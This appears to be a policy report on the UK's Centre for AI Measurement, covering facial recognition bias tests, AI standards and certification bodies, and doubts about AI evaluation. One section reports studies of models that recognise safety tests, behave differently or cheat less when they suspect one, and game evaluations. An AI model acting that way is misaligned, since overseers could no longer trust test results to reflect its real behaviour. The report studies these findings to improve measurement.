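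The *Summary* said that the new software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias", but did not mention the settings. A police force that chose the wrong threshold could bring some of the bias back.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. NPL had photographs of only 60 Black women. If the software produced false matches for 5% of Black women, a test of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. The photographs were also of good quality, and the database was a small fraction of the size of the real one. NPL needs a harder test to find out where Idemia's software fails.

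### A reference set of faces

The photographs and video from 2022 have become almost a measurement standard. Each company sets thresholds on its own scale, so 0.80 on one system can't be directly compared with 3,500 on another, but match rates on the same faces can. NPL also follows a technical standard, ISO/IEC 19795, for running and reporting such tests.

In March 2026, NPL used the collection again to test Corsight's live facial recognition software. At a threshold of 55, the true match rate was 89%, and with a watchlist of 18,000 the false match rate was about one in 5,700, according to NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). NPL judged the software equitable at that threshold but not at 50, where the difference between groups was statistically significant and the worst-affected group had a false match rate above one in 1,000.

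The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, suggests that limit for most live operations. The College says publicly what error rate is acceptable, and NPL measures whether the error rate for each group stays within it, which I think is a better division of labour than in 2023.

### Two guides to trustworthy AI

NPL's general guides are frameworks for people who build AI, rather than reports of tests on working products. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, divide the work into three layers:

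1. **Risk analysis.** Developers identify what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. They record the results in a risk register.
2. **Software engineering.** They design, develop and deploy the system, and test it throughout rather than only at the end.
3. **Measurement.** They choose metrics for qualities such as fairness and privacy, and require the system to meet them.

Risk management mostly follows a framework from NIST. Developers can move between the layers in either direction. For police software, they might list "suggests an innocent person" as a risk, test for it during development, and set a maximum false match rate for each ethnic group. If the software failed for young women, they would go back and change it, or reconsider whether to use it at all.

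Levene and colleagues also distinguish technical principles, such as robustness, from social ones, such as accountability, and place algorithmic fairness between the two. They expect metrics to help with the technical principles and those in between. They use three medical examples to show why a life cycle is needed, but the examples don't show that their own life cycle works.

*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests in more detail. It mainly covers systems that sort things into categories, such as those that classify brain scans as healthy or diseased.

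| What to test | How |
|---|---|
| Input data | Check formats and ranges, and look for errors, missing values and under-represented groups |
| Training | Check that there is enough data and that the model hasn't merely memorised it |
| Uncertainty | Estimate how uncertain the system's predictions are |
| Adaptability | Repeat earlier tests to see whether new data has made the system worse |
| Bias | Measure whether the system harms one group disproportionately |
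| Explainability | Judge whether explanations suit the people who will use them |

They point out that the last few properties are hard to score. Two doctors may agree that a diagnosis is correct but disagree about whether the system's explanation of it is good. Removing sensitive information such as race from the data may not remove bias, because a model can often infer that information from details like a person's address.

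Adel and colleagues recommend third-party testing when developers lack the necessary skills, or when the law or the sensitivity of the system calls for an independent opinion. Such testing can also help developers improve their systems, but it poses risks to data privacy and the developer's reputation.

As a third party in the facial recognition tests, NPL could apply only part of this framework. It ran finished commercial products and recorded their scores. It could show that the Cognitec software produced far more false matches for Black women, but not whether the cause was too few Black women in the training data. An outside tester would need much more access to answer that.

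### From models to whole systems

NPL held its October 2025 meeting at Bushy House, on its Teddington site, in the same month as the Cognitec and Idemia reports. *Getting the Measure of AI*, the report that resulted from the meeting, came out in March 2026 and sets out five principles. The most important for the Centre is to move from measuring AI models to measuring whole systems and their outcomes.

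Facial recognition is a good example of why. The model is the software that compares faces. The system also includes the camera, the database, the threshold, the user who reviews the candidates and the detective who decides what to do next. The outcome that matters is whether police find the right person and leave everyone else alone. NPL measured the model thoroughly, but many of the problems the inspectors found were in the rest of the system.

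A test of the whole system might begin with blurred pictures of volunteers whose identities NPL knows. Trained police users would search a realistic database, and detectives would decide whom to investigate. NPL would then count, for each ethnic group, how often the detectives chose the wrong person.

Human checks could greatly reduce the number of mistakes without spreading them more evenly across ethnic groups. If reviewers rejected 19 out of 20 false matches, whatever the person's ethnicity, the share of searches that put an innocent person under investigation at the Cognitec threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women, and from 0.1% to 0.005% for White women. Black women would still be about 100 times as likely to be affected as White women.

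Tests like this are slower and harder to repeat than running 3,914 searches on a computer. Reviewers differ from each other and get tired, and they may take more care when they know that NPL is watching. Police records could provide some of the missing information, but only if forces recorded what happened after each match. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake.

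## Who else tests, certifies and sets standards for AI?

The Centre can write a good test, but it needs other organisations to use it. In the UK, AISI tests the most advanced models for security risks, BSI publishes technical standards and sells certificates, UKAS checks the certifiers, and a consortium led by BCS is trying to turn AI assurance into a profession. None of them can order a company to have its AI tested. Only the law can require testing, and EU law requires it much more broadly than UK law.

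### The British organisations

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in early 2025. It researches the safety and security of advanced AI and evaluates models, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks AISI focuses on. Its partners include the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office. It has come under the Cabinet Office since the reorganisation of July 2026.

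AISI isn't a regulator and has relied on voluntary agreements with developers to test their models before release. It also publishes research and gives away Inspect, software that other testers can use to run their own evaluations.

The AI Standards Hub, which NPL runs with BSI and the Alan Turing Institute, offers a searchable database of standards, training and events, but doesn't write standards itself. It is mainly useful to people who don't know which of several hundred documents apply to them. Paul Duncan, who spoke about measurement protocols at the Centre's launch, has been NPL's technical lead for the Hub since 2022, so the Centre already has someone who knows the standards field well.

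BSI is the UK's national standards body and runs the committees that write British standards and decide how the UK votes at ISO. It is also a certifier, which charges companies to assess them and their products. In October 2026 it launched three schemes for AI, covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and risk management for products (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

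BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists what appear to be the same three services. For biometrics, BSI checks whether a system meets the EU's rules. For language models, it uses "measurable criteria for quality, safety, and fitness for purpose" to test a model that a company has adapted for its own use. For risk management, it examines how a developer identifies and controls a product's dangers.

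The language model scheme is the closest to the Centre's work. BSI has a commercial reason to make its own test good, but much less reason to make its scores comparable with a competitor's. The Centre could help make scores comparable across tests.

BSI says it won't act as both consultant and certifier for the same client where that might create a conflict of interest, but it still benefits when companies believe they need certificates. When it announced a standard for AI auditors, it cited research in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. The result is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells validation, and survey respondents didn't have to act on their answers.

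UKAS assesses certifiers and laboratories rather than AI. Its main work on AI so far concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage their AI. According to UKAS, a certifier that wants accreditation for this must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers competence, impartiality and consistency. BSI was the first certifier to be accredited. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025, so the January 2026 date given by the trade association BMTA is probably when BMTA reported it. At least one competitor has since been accredited.

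By about October 2026, BSI had awarded its 50th ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a small number for a company that sells them worldwide. Other certifiers also issue them.

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium is the newest of these bodies. DSIT convened it in June 2026, with BCS leading it and the technologist Emma McGuigan as chair, according to Computer Weekly. The trade association techUK runs the consortium's Industry Advisory Group, which represents companies that build, buy and deploy AI, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

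The consortium's tasks include the voluntary code of ethics and the skills framework that the government's roadmap called for, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. techUK's *One year on* lists a third task, mapping the information that developers need to give assurance firms, and says that work on all three had begun.

The map of information could matter a lot to the Centre. For example, a protocol might require the software's confidence in each answer, so that testers can check whether confidence is lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong. If the consortium decides that developers need only hand over the final answers, few firms will be able to follow that protocol. The two bodies should settle this before either finishes its work.

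| Body | What it produces | Must anyone obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for AI Measurement | Test methods, research, help for toolmakers | No |
| AISI | Security tests of advanced models, research, testing software | No |
| AI Standards Hub | Information and training about standards | No |
| BSI, as standards body | Technical standards | Only where a law or contract requires it |
| BSI, as certifier | Test reports and certificates | No, though the law makes some assessments compulsory |
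| UKAS | Accreditation of certifiers and laboratories | Only those that want accreditation |
| AI assurance consortium | Code of ethics, skills framework, map of information needs | No |
| MHRA, the medicines and medical devices regulator | Rules and decisions on medical devices | Yes |

### From a test method to a hospital

Suppose the Centre writes a protocol for measuring how well software spots lung cancer on chest X-rays. The method would normally pass through five stages to influence which software a hospital buys: a protocol, a technical standard, an accredited laboratory, a certificate and a contract.

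NPL controls the protocol, but hospitals hold the X-rays. NPL needs images from patients whose later diagnosis is known, taken at several hospitals on different makes of scanner, that the developers haven't used for training. Hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, so they can't hand the images over freely. Radiologists also have to agree on what counts as a visible cancer. Preparing the data therefore takes a year or more, although the statistics could be finished in weeks.

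To make the protocol a technical standard, NPL has to persuade a committee. It could start with BSI's British committee or go through that committee to SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. An ISO standard often takes around three years. To pass the final vote, it needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against. Developers whose software would do badly on the test can send experts to argue for an easier one. If the Centre finished its protocol in 2027, the standard might well come out in 2030, after the Centre's contract had ended.

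BSI has had a standard for validating healthcare AI, BS 30440, since 2023. The committee could refer to the Centre's protocol in a revision of that standard, which may be quicker than starting a new one.

UKAS and any interested laboratories are responsible for the third stage. UKAS assesses testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the standard that Lancashire's weights and measures laboratory follows. Laboratories can use a method that isn't in any technical standard if they show that it works. A laboratory could therefore seek accreditation for the Centre's protocol as soon as NPL published it, without waiting for a standards committee.

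The obstacle is mostly commercial. A laboratory has to pay for accreditation before it knows whether anyone will buy the test, and hospitals are unlikely to ask for an accredited test that no laboratory offers. The Centre could help by paying the first few laboratories to try the protocol on the same software, which would also show whether their results agreed.

A certificate requires a pass mark, and someone has to choose it. Say the standard requires software to find at least 90% of cancers. The laboratory tests it on X-rays from 400 patients with cancer, and it finds 368, or 92%. The expanded uncertainty is

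2 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 2.7 percentage points

so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 89.3%. Whether the software passes depends on the decision rule, which says how to treat uncertainty near a limit. Under the simplest rule, 92% is more than 90%, so it passes. Under a stricter rule, the whole range has to be above 90%, so it fails. With the same score, it would pass the stricter rule only if the laboratory tested it on about 740 patients with cancer.

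The simple rule is cheaper for developers, but the strict one is safer for patients. Metrologists can explain the consequences of each rule but have no special authority to choose between them. The standard would also need a limit on false alarms, because software could find 100% of cancers by flagging every X-ray.

Developers decide whether to apply for the certificate, and those with the worst software have the least reason to do so. Each time a developer updates its software, the certifier has to decide whether the old result is still valid.

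The hospital controls the last stage. In its contract, it could require a report from an accredited laboratory that used the Centre's protocol or an equivalent, and a new test after every major update. But if only one supplier has taken the test, requiring it leaves the hospital with no choice of supplier. Many hospitals also lack staff who could judge whether another test was equivalent. A supplier might offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, but that doesn't show how many cancers its software misses.

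A central NHS requirement would be much more effective. NHS buyers already use a common checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which covers matters such as clinical safety and data protection. If the NHS added the test to that list, every hospital would start asking developers about it at the same time.

Medical device law is more powerful still, because cancer-detection software must comply with it whatever the contract says, and the MHRA can take unsafe products off the market. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an approved body such as BSI must check the developer's evidence before the product can be sold. If approved bodies began to expect results from the Centre's protocol, most developers would have to produce them, even if no hospital asked for them.

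The best early route is probably for an accredited laboratory to run the protocol and for the results to go straight into a contract. This avoids the two slowest arguments, over the wording of a standard and over the pass mark. The hospital also gets an error rate with its uncertainty, which is more informative than a certificate, but it has to know what to do with that number.

### Where the Centre and AISI overlap

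DSIT asked the Centre to focus its research on highly capable AI systems, which AISI already tests. But the two organisations usually need to answer different questions, even about the same model.

An AI agent might find and exploit a particular kind of security flaw in 10% of attempts. AISI wants to know what a determined attacker could do with it. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A company that wants to use the agent to check its own software may care more about how often it works the first time, which is 10%. Both figures could come from the same test runs, but the first should worry AISI, and the second should probably lead the company to look for a better agent.

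So the Centre and AISI overlap mostly in methods. Both need to know how many tasks to use, how far to trust an AI judge and how much a result depends on the instructions given to the model. In 2025, AISI's own evaluation-science researchers released HiBayES, a statistical package for analysing test results with several layers of variation, such as repeated attempts at tasks from different subject areas. This is very close to the uncertainty work a metrology institute would do.

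AISI also has a much larger budget and access to unreleased models. In 2025 it put its funding at £66 million a year, about 25 times the Centre's average of £2.6 million. If the Centre tried to build its own programme of tests for the most advanced AI, the result would very likely be smaller and worse than AISI's.

The Centre would do better to check and improve the measurements. AISI has good reason to keep some of its test questions secret, since publishing a test on biological weapons could help people who want to make them. The Centre could use harmless tasks to develop methods and publish those methods for AISI to apply to dangerous tasks. NPL could also run comparisons in which AISI and private firms test the same model.

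The two may already have agreed on something like this, but neither has announced it in the places where it would most likely appear. The contract description on Find a Tender mentions working with people who study AI measurement but doesn't name AISI. NPL's launch programme lists an AISI official on a panel but doesn't say how the two would divide the work. The ministerial statement about AISI's partners doesn't mention NPL, but it came out about a year before the government announced the Centre.

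### Efforts abroad

Other governments have divided this work differently. The EU has gone furthest in giving test results and standards legal consequences. The American and Singaporean programmes are more like the Centre's.

| Body | Main job | Published methods | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Measurement research and security tests of advanced models | Guidance on benchmarks and statistics, evaluations of some models | None |
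| Singapore's assurance pilot | Pairing companies that use AI with testing firms | Lessons from 17 applications | None |
| CEN and CENELEC (Europe) | Standards to support the EU AI Act | A quality management standard, with others in draft | Voluntary, but following them helps to show compliance |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | International standards for AI | Standards on management, terminology and testing | Only where a law or contract requires it |
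| International network of AI institutes | Joint tests by governments | Reports on joint tests, a guide to automated evaluation | None |

**United States.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It is the government's main point of contact for companies that want their AI tested. It focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assesses both American and foreign models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the leading American models it tested.

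The US therefore has its metrologists and security testers in one institute, NIST, whereas the UK has them in two that answer to different departments. This should make it easier for NIST to use the same statistical methods in both kinds of work, and some of its guidance on AI tests suggests that it already does. But NIST may find it harder to persuade other countries that its methods are neutral, because it assesses foreign competitors for the US government. NPL has no such role, which could help it when it proposes methods to an international committee.

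CAISI has had much less money than AISI. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for one year to set up CAISI's predecessor. That is still much more than the Centre receives annually.

**Singapore.** The Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025. The government's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit organisation it had set up, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They reported four main lessons in May 2025:

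- Testers should work out which risks matter for the particular application, because general benchmarks rarely cover them.
- Suitable test data usually doesn't exist, so someone has to create it.
- Testers often need to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output.
- AI judges are useful for marking large numbers of answers, but people need to design them carefully and check their work.

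The second lesson supports spending the Centre's money on reference datasets. The third is a reason to take the consortium's map of information needs seriously.

Singapore started with real applications and looked for methods that worked, while the Centre plans to do much of its research on the underlying science. Singapore's approach produced practical advice within about four months. But results from 17 volunteers can't show how well a method works in general, and companies that volunteer probably have better systems than those that don't. The pilot also wasn't designed to check whether two firms testing the same application would get the same answer, which a metrology institute would want to know. Singapore has since turned the pilot into a continuing programme, which may answer that question.

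The **European Union's** AI Act puts legal duties on anyone who sells a "high-risk" AI system in the EU, including British companies. High-risk uses include recruitment, some biometrics and many medical devices. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The Act states most of its technical requirements in general terms, such as requiring a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards are supposed to supply the details. The standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". In practice, a regulator who thinks the company has broken the corresponding part of the law has to show why. A company that uses another method has to show that the method is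 good enough.

CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that coordinate most European standards, announced the first such standard in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). EN 18286 covers quality management systems. The Commission's citation gave it legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

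EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. It doesn't set the number of X-rays a tester should use or the accuracy a cancer detector must reach. Other standards should cover more technical matters but are taking longer. One, on cyber security, was still a draft in July 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). The EU has so far made more progress on managing AI than on measuring it, and so has the UK, with ISO/IEC 42001.

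The delay in the standards was one reason the EU changed the law. The Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act to simplify its implementation.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with organisations "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities". NPL is no longer in an EU country, but it belongs to the European metrology network for mathematics and statistics. BSI remains a member of CEN and CENELEC, so British experts can still help to write the standards.

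BSI published EN 18286 as a British Standard in July 2026 (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026). That doesn't make it law in Britain, but a British developer that also sells in the EU will probably follow it, because running two quality systems would be wasteful. The same would apply to a test method, so the Centre will have far more influence over British companies if it can get its protocol into a European standard than if it relies on the British market alone.

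Certifiers have already started preparing. BSI obtained a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body to assess biometric systems under the Act, because UK-based certifiers can't do this work for the EU. BSI says the accreditation covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical characteristics or try to infer their emotions. In Germany, the TÜV companies, best known for inspecting cars and machinery, have finished piloting their first joint certification programme for AI and are moving it into regular operation, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. If BSI and the TÜV companies use different tests, a developer could choose whichever is easiest to pass.

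**ISO/IEC SC 42** has written international standards for AI since 2017, including ISO/IEC 42001. It has also published documents on testing, such as ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers how to assess software that sorts things into categories. TS 4213 would be a natural starting point for the Centre's cancer protocol. Adam Leon Smith, who spoke at the Centre's launch, has led projects in SC 42 and the European committee on AI.

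SC 42 has no large research budget for testing its methods. Employers generally pay for their staff's time on the committee, which favours big companies over hospitals and small testing firms. The Centre could make a real difference for fairly little money by sending scientists to meetings with results from several laboratories, which are much more likely than opinion to settle an argument about test methods.

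**The international network.** Government AI institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US, Singapore and the EU, formed this network in November 2024. They have carried out joint tests and written the guide to automated evaluation described earlier. The UK has coordinated the network through AISI since December 2025, when the network added "measurement" to its name. It can't impose rules on its members or on companies.

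More governments are setting up institutes of this kind. Germany's institute started work in Berlin in August 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

The network's joint tests are the closest thing in AI to the comparisons that metrology institutes run between their national standards. The main difference is that metrology institutes have also had a formal arrangement since 1999 to recognise each other's calibration certificates. To join, an institute must take part in comparisons and let its peers review its work. Under the arrangement, a British manufacturer doesn't normally need its weights calibrated again in Germany. AI testers have no equivalent, so a developer that has passed a test in London may have to take a similar one in Berlin. AISI has the seat in the network but lacks NPL's decades of experience with the metrology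 arrangement.

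## What are the main doubts about the Centre and its approach?

The Centre is too new for anyone to have judged its results, so most of the criticism concerns AI testing in general. Critics argue that models can detect when they are being tested, that AI changes faster than standards do, and that technical tests miss much of the harm. Doubts about the Centre itself concern its small budget and its ties to the industry it serves.

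### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a metal weight, an advanced AI model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, and such suspicion has become very common. For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure also appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

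A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, so the results from those 96% of trials aren't necessarily wrong. But testers are left with very little direct evidence of how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 trials and never sees the model do anything dangerous. If every trial counts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of dangerous behaviour is below 0.3%. If only the 40 trials without any sign of suspicion count, the limit rises to about 7%. Even in those 40, the model may have recognised the test without writing that down.

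*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and computing tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Its main score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from barely recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

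It's harder to say how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests at the AI company OpenAI and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

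A small experiment on a newer model fits that pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When an extra line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated 7% of the time. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. But the 27-point shift is far larger than the ±3.7 points in the earlier chatbot example, and asking more questions wouldn't reduce it.

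Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, propose a number for such shifts, the "Safety Validity Gap":

gap = |*S*₁ − *S*₂|

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are a model's scores on the same tasks in two contexts, one more test-like than the other. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. When the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%, a gap of 4.8 points. But when the prompt said that the situation was real, compliance fell even further, to 12.2%. Some of the effect therefore probably comes from adding any sort of warning, rather than from recognising a test.

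The results also depended on the marking method. Of 140 differences between prompts, 21 were statistically significant when an AI judge marked the answers, but only one was when a simple keyword search marked the same answers.

A laboratory could report such a gap, preferably with a plus or minus sign to show whether the test makes the model look safer or more dangerous. Developers don't always provide this information. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test recognition shaping Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. According to cheema, Anthropic said little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't correct for it.

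The percentage of cases in which a model recognises that it is being tested is a poor proxy for the recognition that matters for safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between models that suspect a test of their abilities and models that suspect a test of their safety, and shows that the overall percentage can move differently from the percentage of cases in which models suspect a safety test.

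The obvious remedy is to measure behaviour outside the test. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Hsu and Arnesen did the equivalent for AI by comparing test results with records of real use, but OpenAI holds those records. To do the same, NPL would need developers to share such records or users to volunteer their own.

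*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the model recognised the test.

These critics are writing about tests of advanced general-purpose models, not about the Centre. Software that compares faces or reads X-rays doesn't detect when it's being tested, so the problem hardly affects much of what NPL has measured before. It does affect research on highly capable AI, which DSIT told the Centre to focus on.

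Metrologists can also do useful work here, because measurements of how well models recognise tests have hidden sources of error. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variance in their models' judgements came from which AI model had produced the real-use records. A fixed set of questions also made some models look worse at spotting tests than they were.

### Three years for a standard, months for a model

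An ISO standard often takes around three years to prepare. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had released versions 5.1 and 5.2 by mid-November. At that rate, about 14 updates would appear in the time it takes to prepare one standard. Findings about models can go out of date even faster. peralice wrote that models often kept cheating when the test was obvious, and four days later Fable 5.2 became an exception.

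The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, describes the pace of AI development as "extraordinary". In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get far less time with a model before its release. The article also reports that the soaring cost of computing is holding testers back.

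Careful measurement makes the shortage of time worse. Under the chatbot protocol described earlier, two doctors would each have to mark 10,000 answers. At one minute per answer, that would take each doctor about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. A hospital can wait that long before it buys a chatbot, but a developer that plans to release a model next week probably won't.

NPL knows about the problem. When it published the report by Wright and colleagues, Hoffmann wrote that "standards and governance must keep pace" with AI. Standards are unlikely to keep pace if that means writing a new technical standard for each generation of models, but much of a good protocol doesn't need to change that often. The formula for the standard error is older than computers, and the rules for drawing questions at random, keeping records and reporting uncertainty should also last for years. The questions,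 the wording of the prompts and the software that connects a model to its tools go out of date much sooner.

The Centre could therefore publish a protocol with a stable core and replaceable parts, and number each version. Li and colleagues built their test this way so that users can swap in new records as models and benchmarks change. NPL can revise its own document without asking a committee.

Revisions make it harder to compare old results with new ones. To link two versions, NPL could store five open models and test them on both. Suppose they score 4 points lower on the new version on average, and the drop varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points. Laboratories can then add 4 points to new scores before comparing them with old ones. The standard uncertainty of this correction is

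2 / √5 = 0.9 points

Every revision adds another link to the chain, and after nine, if the errors are independent, the uncertainty from the links alone is 0.9 × √9 = 2.7 points. A model that happens to be unusually good at the new questions would add more. Frequent revision keeps a test relevant but gradually makes its new scores harder to compare with old ones, so NPL should revise a protocol when there's evidence that it has stopped working, such as leaked questions or scores close to 100%, rather than on a fixed schedule.

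Technical standards could still help, because a standard can refer to another document without giving its date, in which case the latest version applies. A standard could require laboratories to follow the Centre's current protocol, and NPL could then update the questions without revising the standard. Committees may not like this, because it would let NPL change what they had agreed to. The committees could limit NPL to changing the protocol's replaceable parts.

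This doubt also concerns AI testing in general. It's a strong argument against making ISO standards the Centre's main product, but a weaker one against protocols, provided NPL has the staff to maintain them. The contract pays for the work only until March 2030, and a protocol that nobody updates after that could do harm if buyers keep trusting it.

### Harm outside the software

Accurate software can still lead to bad results if the people who use it are too busy to check it for mistakes, or if their managers use the time it saves badly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, made a version of this argument in its May 2026 briefing paper, *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*. The paper is about whether AI saves public services time and money, not about safety tests or the Centre, but much of its criticism also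 applies to them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most studies of AI in the public sector count hours or pounds saved and don't check whether services improved (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). Some studies ask workers to estimate how much time AI has saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer, according to *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of the institute's associate directors. Others ask AI models which tasks AI can do, which is circular, as Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* explains.

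Parker's best example is software that writes up social workers' conversations. Social workers thought it could give them more time with the people they help, but some managers implied they might assign more cases instead. Suppose the software saves two social workers in different councils four hours a week each. One gives 20 families 12 more minutes each. The other takes on four more families, has no extra time for the first 20 and eventually quits. The software would get the same score in both councils on a test of how accurately it transcribes speech.

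The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) examined tests of general-purpose AI models. Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the institute, called evaluations "worth investing in" but warned against basing policy on them alone, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. The institute also suggested letting regulators scrutinise models and possibly block the release of unsafe ones, neither of which the Centre can do.

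NPL largely agrees with the institute in its stated principles. Those in the report by Wright and colleagues include measuring real-world impacts rather than models, taking account of context, and continuing to check systems after an organisation adopts them. NPL's work so far is narrower. Its call for evidence concentrated on what Crick calls the "technical foundations" of assurance, though it recognised that governance matters too. Its facial recognition tests left out the police officers who review the matches, and inspectors later found serious problems with that review.

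One reason is that whole systems are expensive to measure. Suppose NPL tests a medical chatbot in ten hospitals, with 200 patients in each, and 5% of all the patients receive a wrong answer. If the 2,000 results were independent, the expanded uncertainty would be about 1 point. But patients in the same hospital share its staff and routines. With a correlation of just 0.05 between their results, the formula for grouped questions makes the uncertainty 3.3 times as large:

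√(1 + 199 × 0.05) = 3.3

NPL would have to report 5% ± 3.2 points. The 2,000 patients would provide about as much information as 183 independent ones, and adding more patients from the same ten hospitals would narrow that margin very little. NPL would need more hospitals, each of which would have to agree to take part.

Metrologists can still help with much of what the institute wants. It recommends that researchers report ranges instead of single figures, use several methods, and measure "what matters, not just what is easy to quantify". NPL could check workers' guesses about time saved against observed times, much as it would calibrate an instrument. The last recommendation is about choosing the right quantity to measure, which metrologists also regard as the first step.

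But they have no special expertise in what should matter to a family with a social worker, or in whether police should scan faces in the street at all. The Centre needs social scientists and the people affected to help design the test for the first question, and the second is for Parliament and the public to decide. The Centre could use one of its three required collaborations or industry events for a joint study of a whole system, which would show whether it takes its own principles seriously.

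### £2.6 million a year

The Centre's budget is small next to what the government spends on other AI programmes.

| Programme | Public money |
|---|---|
| Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million over four years, or about £2.6 million a year |
| NPL's 2025 research for DSIT on AI adoption | £67,472 in total |
| AISI | £66 million a year, according to its 2025 figure |
| Two AI labs led by Oxford and University College London | Up to £60 million in total |

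The two university labs are to develop open-source AI that costs less to run, according to *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper* (Young, 2026). The government has offered them almost six times as much as it gave the Centre. But the Centre's funding is more than 150 times the value of NPL's previous contract with DSIT.

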